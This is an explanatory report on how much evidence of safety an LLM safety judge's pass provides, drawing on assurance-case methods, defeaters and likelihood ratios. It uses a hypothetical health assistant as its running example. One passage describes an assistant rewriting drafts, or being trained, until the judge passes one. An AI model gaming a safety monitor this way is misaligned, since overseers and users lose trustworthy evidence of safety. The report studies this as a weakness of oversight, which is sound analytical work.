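# How Much Evidence of Safety a Pass from an LLM Judge Provides

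## What an LLM judge is and what a safety argument needs

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads another model's output and returns a verdict on it against written criteria. When the criteria concern safety, the verdict is usually "safe" or "unsafe", and "safe" is a pass. Judges cost little and work fast, so developers use them where there is too much output for people to read. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls them the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. Developers then cite the passes as evidence that a model, or one of its answers, is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the judge errs and on what the developer wants to conclude from the pass. Safety engineers set out questions of this kind in an assurance case, a method they developed for systems such as aircraft and railways.

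### From output to verdict

A safety judge needs the content to be judged and a policy that defines what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable judges. The developer supplies the content and the policy, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A trained classifier, which is an older kind of filter, is not given the policy. Instead, developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and the classifier learns from them to separate safe content from unsafe. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain a classifier, but with a judge they only have to edit the policy. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its judges, which also take more time and computing power to run.

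The policy that Alloula and colleagues wrote for their experiments, modelled on those of leading AI companies, gives an idea of the genre. It names five categories of content and sorts each by severity, and only high-severity content counts as unsafe. Under self-harm, for instance, news, academic work, statistics and resources for victims are low severity and everything else is high. A judge that follows such a policy has two jobs. It must work out which category the content belongs to and how severe it is, and it must then apply the rule. For content *x* and policy *s*, Alloula and colleagues write the verdict as

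ŷ = g(h(x), s),

where h(x) is the judge's estimate of category and severity and g is the application of the policy to that estimate. Errors can enter at either step. The correct verdict also depends on *s*: a request about alcohol may be unsafe under a policy for one country and harmless under a policy for another. "Safe" is therefore always short for "safe under this policy".

The prompt is the text that wraps the content and the policy and tells the judge what to do with them. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prints a full prompt for judging agents, which are models that use software tools as well as write text. A review template holds the user's request, the surrounding context and the record of what the agent did. An "output contract" then lists the fields the reply must contain so that a program can read it, and a final instruction asks for the review. Much of the template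 tells the judge how to handle hard cases. For example, the judge should not accept a user's consent as sufficient evidence of safety, or flag a harmless discussion merely because harm is conceivable. The template also tells the judge that an empty log from an earlier screening step "is not proof of safety".

Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. The same judge may reply differently on another run. Alloula and colleagues ran each of their judges with five random seeds and averaged the results, but in everyday use a pass often comes from a single run.

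Judges work in three main settings. The first is the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, on medical questions. The judge checked 41,180 criteria, each in its own request, and 12,218 of them described content that an answer should avoid. The second setting is the decision to release a model. Developers publish a system card with a new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure for difficult conversations. This is the share of those conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. If a model does the grading, a rate like this is the share of conversations that the judge passed.

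The remaining setting is live filtering. OpenAI runs an internal judge, Safety Reasoner, on its image and video generators to block unsafe output during generation. For topics such as biology and self-harm, the judge reviews only content that small, fast classifiers have flagged as relevant. Sometimes it does so while the conversation continues, which avoids delays, but OpenAI may then intervene only after the user has seen unsafe content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

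### A claim about an output and a claim about a system

People cite passes from an LLM judge to support two different claims. One is that a particular output is safe. The other is that a system is rarely unsafe, which is a claim about a rate over all the text the system will produce in some setting. Live filters depend on the first claim because they block or release individual answers, while system cards depend on the second.

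Neither claim implies the other. An assistant that gives one unsafe answer in a hundred may deserve to be called rarely unsafe, but that does not help the person who receives the unsafe answer. A pass on one answer is almost no evidence that the next ten thousand are safe.

A claim about a system also needs a description of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's "harmless response rate" on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The same model scored 94.67% when testers reached it directly, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), and 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site, which has one. The choice of test material matters as much. OpenAI built the difficult conversations used to test GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do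 not represent average traffic. The strictness of the grading also affects the rate. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses had discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

### Counting a judge's errors

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical example with invented numbers. An assistant answers consumers' health questions, and an LLM judge checks every answer against a written policy. Under that policy, an answer is unsafe if a person who followed it could be seriously harmed, for example because it gives a wrong dose or advises someone with heart attack symptoms to wait at home. Asking an assistant about health is common. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health by early 2026.

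To find out how often the judge is wrong, somebody has to supply verdicts to compare it with. Such a verdict is a reference label, and it usually comes from trained people, here physicians who apply the same policy. Four quantities follow:

- The **base rate** is the share of answers that are unsafe before any judging. In the example it is 1%.
- The **miss rate**, *m*, is the share of unsafe answers that the judge passes. In the example it is 10%.
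- The **false-alarm rate**, *f*, is the share of safe answers that the judge flags as unsafe. In the example it is 5%.
- The **pass rate** is the share of all answers that the judge passes, whatever their label.

For 10,000 answers the example works out as follows.

| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correct passes) | 9,415 |
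| **Judge flags** | 90 (correct flags) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Each error rate is calculated within one column, so *m* is 10 out of 100 and *f* is 495 out of 9,900. The miss rate is the fraction of unsafe answers that pass. It is easy to confuse with the fraction of passed answers that are unsafe, which is calculated from the top row and also depends on the base rate.

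Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The judge in the table is right on 9,495 answers, or about 95%. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would be right on 99% but would miss every unsafe answer.

Papers name these errors differently because they differ on which class they call "positive". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes "correct" as the positive class. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that the judge accepts a good response, and its specificity, q₀, is the chance that the judge rejects a bad one. In safety terms, 1 − q₀ is the miss rate and 1 − q₁ the false-alarm rate, so the paper's illustrative judge, with 1 − q₀ = 0.3 and 1 − q₁ = 0.1, has *m* = 30% and *f* = 10%. A false positive is then a bad response that the judge accepts. Anthropic uses the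 same phrase for the opposite error, a legitimate request that a safety classifier blocks by mistake. The health judge would have a sensitivity of 95% under Lee and colleagues' convention and 90% if "unsafe" were the positive class. Below, *m* is always the share of unsafe outputs that the judge passes and *f* the share of safe outputs that it flags, and figures from papers with other conventions are converted to these terms.

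The reference label also warrants caution. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth and state that they assume people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. But physicians often disagree. HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, includes 29,511 cases in which physicians marked whether a response met a criterion, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports disagreement in 22.5% of them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared two physicians on 911 such items and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.512, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project then adjudicated a single label for each item.

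These figures are for individual criteria, many of them about quality, and physicians may disagree less about whether an answer is "safe" or "unsafe". Still, a miss rate of 10% means that the judge passed 10% of the answers the labellers called unsafe. The share of dangerous answers it missed could differ if some of the labels are wrong.

### What an assurance case adds

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) requires contractors to produce a safety case, which it defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers properties such as security. The argument must also demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system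 is safe. Test results, including an LLM judge's verdicts, do not meet that requirement until somebody has explained why they are enough. The ministry also expects the argument to match the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances.

Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the ministry's 2005 revision of the standard stopped prescribing specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through explicit arguments. Under this approach, a developer who reports that a judge checked every output has described a process, but still has to argue why that check shows the system is safe.

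Regulators in other fields ask for much the same. According to the ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), almost all highly complex industries, particularly those with hazardous processes, are now regulated through a safety case. Some of the reasons it gives are practical. A written case preserves the grounds for a decision after the people who made it have left, and courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. A safety case also directs effort to the largest risks and lets people who did not do the work assess the reasoning.

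Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements.

| Element | Drawn as | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence that can be true or false |
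| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

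Two kinds of arrow join them. "Supported by" links a claim to whatever backs it, and "in context of" attaches a context, an assumption or a justification. No goal may support itself, even by a roundabout route. A small fragment of a case for the health assistant might run like this:

```
GOAL G1: The assistant is acceptably safe for consumer health questions.
  in context of  CONTEXT C1: The written safety policy
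  supported by   STRATEGY S1: Argue over each kind of harmful answer
      in context of  ASSUMPTION A1: The list of kinds of harm is complete.
      in context of  JUSTIFICATION J1: The policy defines "unsafe" by kind of harm.
      supported by   GOAL G2: The assistant rarely recommends a dangerous dose.
          supported by  SOLUTION Sn1: Judge verdicts on answers about doses
      supported by   GOAL G3: The assistant rarely plays down an emergency.
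          supported by  SOLUTION Sn2: Judge verdicts on urgent symptoms
```

The judge's passes appear at the bottom of the diagram as solutions. The author draws the arrow from G2 to Sn1 to assert that these passes are enough to establish G2. A reader can see that step and ask why they are enough, but the arrow does not show that they are. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly that GSN documents an argument and does not establish that the argument is true.

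Engineers have long seen evidence fail to support the claim it is cited for. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, lists ways this can happen with software tests. The tests may cover too little, or the testers may unknowingly have run a different version of the system. The test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether a test came out right, may also be faulty. An LLM judge is a test oracle, and the one in the example passes one in ten unsafe answers. The paper recommends recording what remains unknown about such evidence as an "assurance deficit" and arguing separately for how much confidence the evidence deserves.

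## The argument that leads from a judge's verdict to a safety claim

In the diagram for the health assistant, one arrow joins the claim that the assistant rarely recommends a dangerous dose to the judge's verdicts on answers about doses. That arrow represents several steps, any of which can fail. They are easiest to see for a single answer. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old, and the judge passes the assistant's reply, answer A. The argument has to lead from that verdict to the claim that answer A is safe. A claim about how rarely the assistant errs needs the same steps for many answers, and some statistics.

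### Two moves from the verdict to the claim

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask authors to bring evidence into an argument in two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is. The second step replaces that claim with one about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the step from a measured claim to a useful one a substitution. In their software testing example, the measured claim is that the tests exercised the required parts of the program. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. The substitution needs a theory that connects test coverage to unreachable code, and it may need a side condition.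 Here the engineers must have measured coverage on the code that the machine executes, not on the source code that programmers write. Bloomfield and Rushby note that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

For answer A, the measured claim is that the judge returned "safe". The log shows this, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The useful claim is that answer A is safe for the child. To connect them, the developer needs a reason to think that a pass indicates safety, and the usual reason is a validation study, which scores the judge against physicians' reference labels. In GSN the argument looks like this:

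```
GOAL G4 (useful claim): Answer A is safe for the child.
  in context of  CONTEXT C1: The written safety policy
  supported by   STRATEGY S2: Infer safety from the pass of a validated judge
      in context of  CONTEXT C2: The judge's input (last question and answer)
      supported by   GOAL G5 (measured claim): The judge returned "safe" for answer A.
          supported by  SOLUTION Sn3: The logged verdict
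      supported by   GOAL G6 (side condition): The judge rarely passes unsafe answers like A.
          supported by  SOLUTION Sn4: The validation study
```

Core GSN has no symbol for a side condition. An author could write G6 as an assumption, but assumptions in GSN go unsupported, and G6 badly needs support. Writing it as a goal does not change the logic. If S is the measured claim, W the side condition and C the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby read the step as

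(W ∧ S) ⊃ C,

which means that if W and S are both true, then C is true. The side condition is a premise like any other. Without it, the measured claim has no force: the log entry for answer A would look exactly the same if the judge passed everything.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every such step to be deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion, because a looser step can hide a safety flaw. The step to G4 is not deductive, because the judge in the example passes one in ten unsafe answers, and answer A could be one of them. Strengthening G6 to "the judge is right about answer A" would assume what the argument is supposed to establish. It is better to weaken G4 to the claim that answer A belongs to a group in which about one answer in a thousand is unsafe. The evidence could support that claim, since 10 of the 9,415 passed answers are unsafe. People can then debate whether one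 in a thousand is acceptable for children's doses.

### The burden of proof moves to the check

The argument in the diagram depends entirely on the judge and includes nothing about how the developer built or trained the assistant. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and a hospital in Bradford, argues that when LLMs do safety-critical work, the safety argument should focus on the "evaluation points", where a person or another model checks the output. Developers may have little or no data on the errors an LLM makes in a critical task, so the burden of proof moves to these checks, whether people or models do them.

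To see what such a check would have to prove, they built a simulated clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One LLM plays the anaesthetist and summarises the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries. An LLM judge then scores how well the anaesthetist's summary agrees with each specialist's, from 0 to 100. Coverage of the specialist's risks and handling of critical items each make up 30% of the score, correctness and specificity together make up 20%, and priorities and recommended actions make up 10% each. If the anaesthetist's summary omits a major item that the specialist's evidence supports, the score cannot exceed 69 and a person reviews the case.

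They worry about bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to high oxygen levels for years. A patient who once took it may suffer fatal lung damage under routine anaesthesia. If both models overlook the drug in the patient's record, their summaries agree, the score can be high, and nothing triggers a review. Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, because these would depend on the model used. The example therefore shows that the check can fail this way, but not how often.

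Parts of the score were also hard to trace. The LLM described coverage as a simple fraction of matched items, but the prompt it had written for the judge did not include that formula. The prompt also required the judge to penalise inaccuracies but did not specify by how much. Clegg and colleagues conclude that judges in critical settings need explicit formulas, traceable evidence and proof that the calculations are deterministic, for example because ordinary program code performs them. These measures would show how the judge arrived at a number, but they would not solve the bleomycin problem, because an exact calculation on two lists that both lack the drug still gives a high score. A plain verdict of "safe" has even less arithmetic to inspect, so a developer who uses one has to rely mostly on measured error rates.

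### A separate argument for confidence

Supporting those error rates could take many pages on who labelled the answers, how the developer chose the answers, and which software extracted the verdicts. Hawkins and colleagues warn against putting all this into the safety argument, because the result tends to be long and rambling, and reviewers overlook its weak points. They recommend linking a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and its hazards, to a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument.

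Under this rule G6 would move to the confidence argument, because it is about the judge and not the assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep it in the main argument as a side condition. G6 is in the main argument in the diagram too, because so much depends on it, but its placement matters less than writing the condition down and supporting it.

Hawkins and colleagues connect the two arguments at "assurance claim points", which they draw as black squares on the arrows of the diagram. Each square marks something that the author has asserted without defending it, and there are three types:

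- An **asserted inference** is the claim that the lower goals are enough to establish the goal above them. In the diagram this is the step through S2.
- An **asserted context** is the claim that a piece of context is appropriate and free of flaws. C1 and C2 are contexts.
- An **asserted solution** is the claim that an item of evidence is trustworthy and suits the goal it supports. Sn3 and Sn4 are solutions.

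Trustworthiness is usually easier to argue than suitability. A developer can show quite easily that nobody altered the log and that the software read the verdict correctly, but showing that the verdict is good evidence about a child's dose takes much more work.

At each point, the confidence argument has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true, that the remaining assurance deficits have been identified, and that these deficits are too small to cause concern. A developer who reports only that the judge agreed with physicians 95% of the time has offered some grounds but has not addressed the deficits.

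### The assurance deficits of a pass

Hawkins and colleagues describe a deficit as a blind spot. Nobody has looked there, and looking might reveal evidence for or against the safety claim. It therefore helps to ask what counter-evidence we would find if the worry were justified. A pass from an LLM judge has at least six deficits.

| Assertion | Deficit | Counter-evidence to expect if the deficit is real |
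|---|---|---|
| Context (C1) | The policy omits the harm. | Injuries or complaints after answers that broke no rule in the policy |
| Context (C2) | The judge lacked context that it needed. | Verdicts that change when the judge receives the whole conversation |
| Solution (Sn4) | The reference labels are wrong or contested. | A second panel of physicians that reverses many of the labels |
| Solution (Sn4) | The judge's model or prompt has changed since the study. | Different verdicts when the current judge repeats the study |
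| Inference (S2) | The developer validated the judge on other kinds of output. | A higher miss rate on newly labelled answers that resemble A |
| Inference (S2) | Somebody selected the output because it passed. | A larger share of unsafe answers among selected passes than among other passes |

Safety policies omit some harms. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, several of them designed for children. Of the 144 categories they could classify by what the definition describes, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the system's effect on the user. None covers a child who mentions that another person is hurting them. In their example, a child asks for help with volcano homework and adds that her arm hurts because her mother's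 boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A reply that explains volcanoes and ignores the arm breaks none of the rules, so a judge that applied them perfectly would pass it.

The other 30 definitions were too vague to classify, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. However, chatbots do give such replies. Egal and Taskin sent five messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies asked the open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. The health assistant's policy has the same gap, because it defines an unsafe answer by what could happen to a person who follows it. Following correct advice on how to dress a burn harms nobody, even if the child has just said that an adult caused the burn. Some developers of judges acknowledge the general problem. For example, *ConsisGuard* (2026) states that the written "constitution" its judge reasons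 from may not be exhaustive.

Even when the policy is complete, the judge may lack the facts needed to apply it. The judge of answer A received only the last question and the answer. If the parent had written earlier that the child had already taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol, the same dose could be dangerous and the judge would not know. The developer can fix this by giving the judge the whole conversation. But if the parent never mentioned the cold remedy, no judge of the text can take it into account. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mental health, where a response may help one user and harm another depending on things that evaluators cannot observe.

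The miss rate in the validation study is only as reliable as the reference labels. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 LLM responses to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric with eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong "safe" label could do the most harm.

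Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible ideas of good care, not because they were careless. Their ideas differed in how much they stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural background. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that none of them holds. This evidence is limited, since there were only three raters and they used a five-point scale rather than giving verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". Still, a judge validated against one of these psychiatrists could have a very different miss rate when compared with another.

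Labellers still disagree when they are models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of LLM labellers on BeaverTails, a collection of safety examples, and found conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items. Models also help label some of the reference sets used to test judges. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, three LLMs propose each label, a fourth decides some of the cases, and human experts check a sample. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those four models would score well on the items no expert checked.

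Developers can at least show how contested their labels are. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people labelled 120 records of AI agents at work and had some disagreement on 62 of them. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with the written policy, even when two people read the same document. The researchers settled the disputes in a meeting, wrote down their reasons and published the original labels alongside the final ones.

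The study may also describe a judge that no longer exists. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses a test oracle that engineers validated thoroughly on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, the old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby give such evidence no value unless there is further information about the oracle and the changes.

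An LLM judge's requirements are its policy, which a developer can edit in minutes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that the top claim of an assurance case name the versions of the system and its models, and that the supporting evidence indicate which changes require new validation. For a judge, the assurance case should also name the versions of the prompt and the policy. If only the model or the prompt has changed, the developer can rerun the judge on the old validation set with little effort. If the policy has changed, physicians may also need to relabel the answers in that set.

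**Inferences.** Even if the labels are right and the judge has not changed, the inference from the study to answer A can fail. If the physicians labelled only answers to adults' questions about themselves, a miss rate of 10% may not hold for children's doses. An update to the assistant can cause the same problem, because the new answers may contain errors that the old ones did not. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns reviewers not to attack valid evidence when the problem is how the author uses it. Here the study is valid, so the reviewer should challenge S2.

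Selection is easier to miss. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The data came only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, and advised armouring the engines.

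Something similar happens when a developer has the assistant rewrite each flagged answer until the judge passes one, or trains the assistant to earn passes. Suppose the assistant writes up to 20 drafts for a difficult question, all of them unsafe, and shows the parent the first one that passes. If each unsafe draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all the drafts were safe, one would almost certainly pass. The parent will probably see a passed answer either way, so the pass does little to distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe one. The judge's errors on similar drafts are unlikely to be independent, which would change the figure. To calculate it properly, a reader needs to know how many drafts the judge rejected, which a log of only the final verdict doesn't show.

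### From a gap to a specific objection

A deficit is something nobody knows, while a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the example argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A **rebutting** defeater is a counterexample to the conclusion, such as Tweety being a penguin. An **undermining** defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as Tweety really being a bat. An **undercutting** defeater is a reason to doubt the inference even if the evidence is correct, such as Tweety belonging to a species that flies but being too young to do so.

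Each kind can apply to answer A:

- **Rebutting:** A pharmacist reads answer A and finds that the dose is twice the maximum for the child's weight. G4 is false, whatever the judge returned.
- **Undermining:** The validation study tested the judge with last month's prompt. Sn4 is then not evidence about the judge that passed answer A.
- **Undercutting:** Answer A was the assistant's twentieth draft, and the judge had flagged the other nineteen. The verdict is genuine and the study is sound, but G4 no longer follows.

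Authors differ in the terms they use. Bloomfield and Rushby use only "rebutting" and "undercutting" in their 2020 paper, and count the outdated test oracle as an undercutting defeater. Goodenough and colleagues treat a very similar case, a review of a design that is no longer current, as undermining.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat a claim affected by an open defeater as unsupported until somebody investigates, along with every claim that depends on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to safety cases for the most advanced AI models. An unresolved question about the judge's prompt would leave G6 and G4 unsupported, as well as the top claim of any safety case that relies on them. Answer A might still be safe, but the argument would not have shown it.

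If the developer reruns the current judge on the validation set and gets the same results, those results refute the defeater about the prompt. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping the refuted defeater in the file as a comment for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If the results differ, the defeater stands, and the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity of each defeater, and calls this especially critical when somebody dismisses one. Without such a record, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer checked how many drafts the judge had flagged or never thought to check.

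Goodenough and colleagues also argue that a successful test is evidence only when one knows which reason for doubt it removes. The pass on answer A removes doubt about whether this judge, with this prompt, would object to the answer, but it does not remove any of the six deficits in the table.

### Accepting the deficits that remain

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit, and the developer of the health assistant could use any of them. The developer could change the design, for example by having the assistant copy doses from an approved table, or restrict the system's use, perhaps by having it refuse questions about children's doses. The developer could also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as checks by a pharmacist, or strengthen the confidence argument by having physicians label more answers about children. Only the last method improves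 what is known about the judge, while the other three make the safety claim depend less on the judge.

No developer can remove every deficit, and Hawkins and colleagues ask only that the effort match the risk. To accept a remaining deficit, the developer must argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that it would weaken the safety argument only slightly, or both. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the safety argument for an insulin pump relies on a design document that the word processor might have corrupted. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document.

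Both arguments are harder to make for an LLM judge. A lack of reported faults is reassuring for a word processor, because users tend to notice a corrupted document. When a judge passes an unsafe answer, nothing marks the mistake, and a parent whose child falls ill may never connect the illness with the assistant's advice. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked the answers the judge passed for misses.

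The second argument requires something else in the system that would catch the judge's mistakes. In the health assistant's safety case, the judge's verdicts are the only evidence that the assistant rarely recommends a dangerous dose, so any weakness in the judge directly weakens that claim. A simple program that compared each dose with an approved table would help with doses, but it wouldn't support the claim that the assistant rarely plays down an emergency. Hawkins and colleagues also advise authors to check whether separate lines of argument have the same deficits. The claims about doses and emergencies rely on the same judge and the same policy, even though they look separate in the diagram. One bad edit to the judge's prompt could weaken both.

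## How much one pass should change belief in one output

The parent who asked about paracetamol knows only that the judge passed answer A. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the judge is to pass a safe answer and how likely it is to pass a dangerous one.

### Comparing a claim with its negation

A judge that passes every health answer gives the correct verdict on 99% of them, but its passes are no evidence of safety. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) separate confidence in a claim from confidence that the evidence justifies it. The probability of a claim C given evidence E, P(C | E), may be high simply because P(C) was already high. They want evidence that discriminates between C being true and C being false, so E should be much more probable if C is true.

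Evidence that seems to fit a claim can count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat a puzzle by the statistician I. J. Good, in which we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. We are about ten times as likely to pick a black raven in the second world, so picking one is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

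Good and Alan Turing measured discrimination in their wartime codebreaking by comparing these two probabilities:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

For answer A, C is "the answer is safe" and E is "the judge passed it". P(E | C) is 1 − *f*, or 0.95, and P(E | ¬C) is the miss rate *m*, or 0.10. The fraction inside the logarithm is the **likelihood ratio of a pass**, (1 − *f*) / *m*, which here is 9.5. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.98. The judge that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so its measure is 0.

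The ratio shows how to update a belief. Bayes' rule gives P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / P(E), and the same formula holds for ¬C. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

P(C | E) / P(¬C | E) = [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ] × [ P(C) / P(¬C) ].

In words, the odds after the pass are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If answer A had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the odds were 99 to 1 that it was safe. The pass raises them to about 940 to 1, so the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.11%. But if the parent's question is of a kind that the assistant gets wrong half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise only to 9.5 to 1. The chance that the answer is unsafe is then still about 9.5%. (The two 9.5s are a coincidence.)

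### Measures that compare belief before and after

Two other measures compare the claim's probability before and after the evidence. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes proposed dividing the later probability by the earlier one and taking the logarithm: log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed subtracting the earlier probability from the later one: P(C | E) − P(C).

For the same pass from the same judge, they vary greatly with the starting belief.

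| Chance of "unsafe" before the pass | Chance after the pass | Good | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

When 99% of answers are safe to begin with, even a perfect judge could not score above 0.01 on Eells' measure, because a pass can raise the probability that an answer is safe only from 0.99 to 1. Someone deciding whether to rely on answer A may want to know the size of that increase. But a developer reporting the strength of the evidence should give the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on the judge's error rates and readers can combine it with their own starting belief.

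Bloomfield and Rushby see value in using several measures, because each makes an assessor estimate something different. They call a move from "neutral" (a probability of 0.5) to "confident" (0.9) "rather lukewarm", with a Keynes measure of 0.26. The last row of the table shows almost the same move. In such a case they suggest a measure like Good's, which requires estimating P(E | ¬C). Here, the assessor has to imagine that the dose in answer A is dangerous and ask whether the judge would have passed the answer anyway.

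Doctors use likelihood ratios too, but they usually put the probability of the test result given disease in the numerator. If "unsafe" is the disease and a pass is a negative test, their ratio is *m* / (1 − *f*), or about 0.105 for the health judge. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies the conventional bands to tests for a grapevine disease. Under these bands, a ratio below 0.1 produces a large and often conclusive change in belief, and one between 0.1 and 0.2 produces a moderate change. A pass from the health judge therefore produces a moderate change, though its ratio is close to the cutoff for a large one.

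### Why a strict judge can give a weak pass

A pass from a judge that flags almost everything can be weak evidence of safety, even if the judge misses few unsafe answers. Medicine has a rule of thumb, "SnOut", that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* challenges this rule, and the likelihood ratio shows why it can fail. Suppose a strict judge flags 95% of unsafe answers but also 90% of safe ones. Its miss rate is half that of the health judge, yet the likelihood ratio of its pass is only 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. If 1% of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the judge passes 990 safe answers and 5 unsafe ones, so 0.5% of the passed answers are still unsafe.

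Making a judge stricter strengthens the evidence from a pass only if it reduces passes of harmful responses by a larger factor than passes of harmless ones. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability instead of a written verdict, on 1,609 responses that people had labelled. When they accepted only verdicts with at least 93% confidence, Jev passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%. Their counts imply a likelihood ratio of about 7 or 8 for a confident pass. At 99% confidence, Jev passed only 1.9% of the harmful responses, and the ratio rose to between 13 and 23. However, Jev's confidence fell below 99% on 63% of all the responses, which a person or another system would have had to judge.

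### The validation set limits the weight

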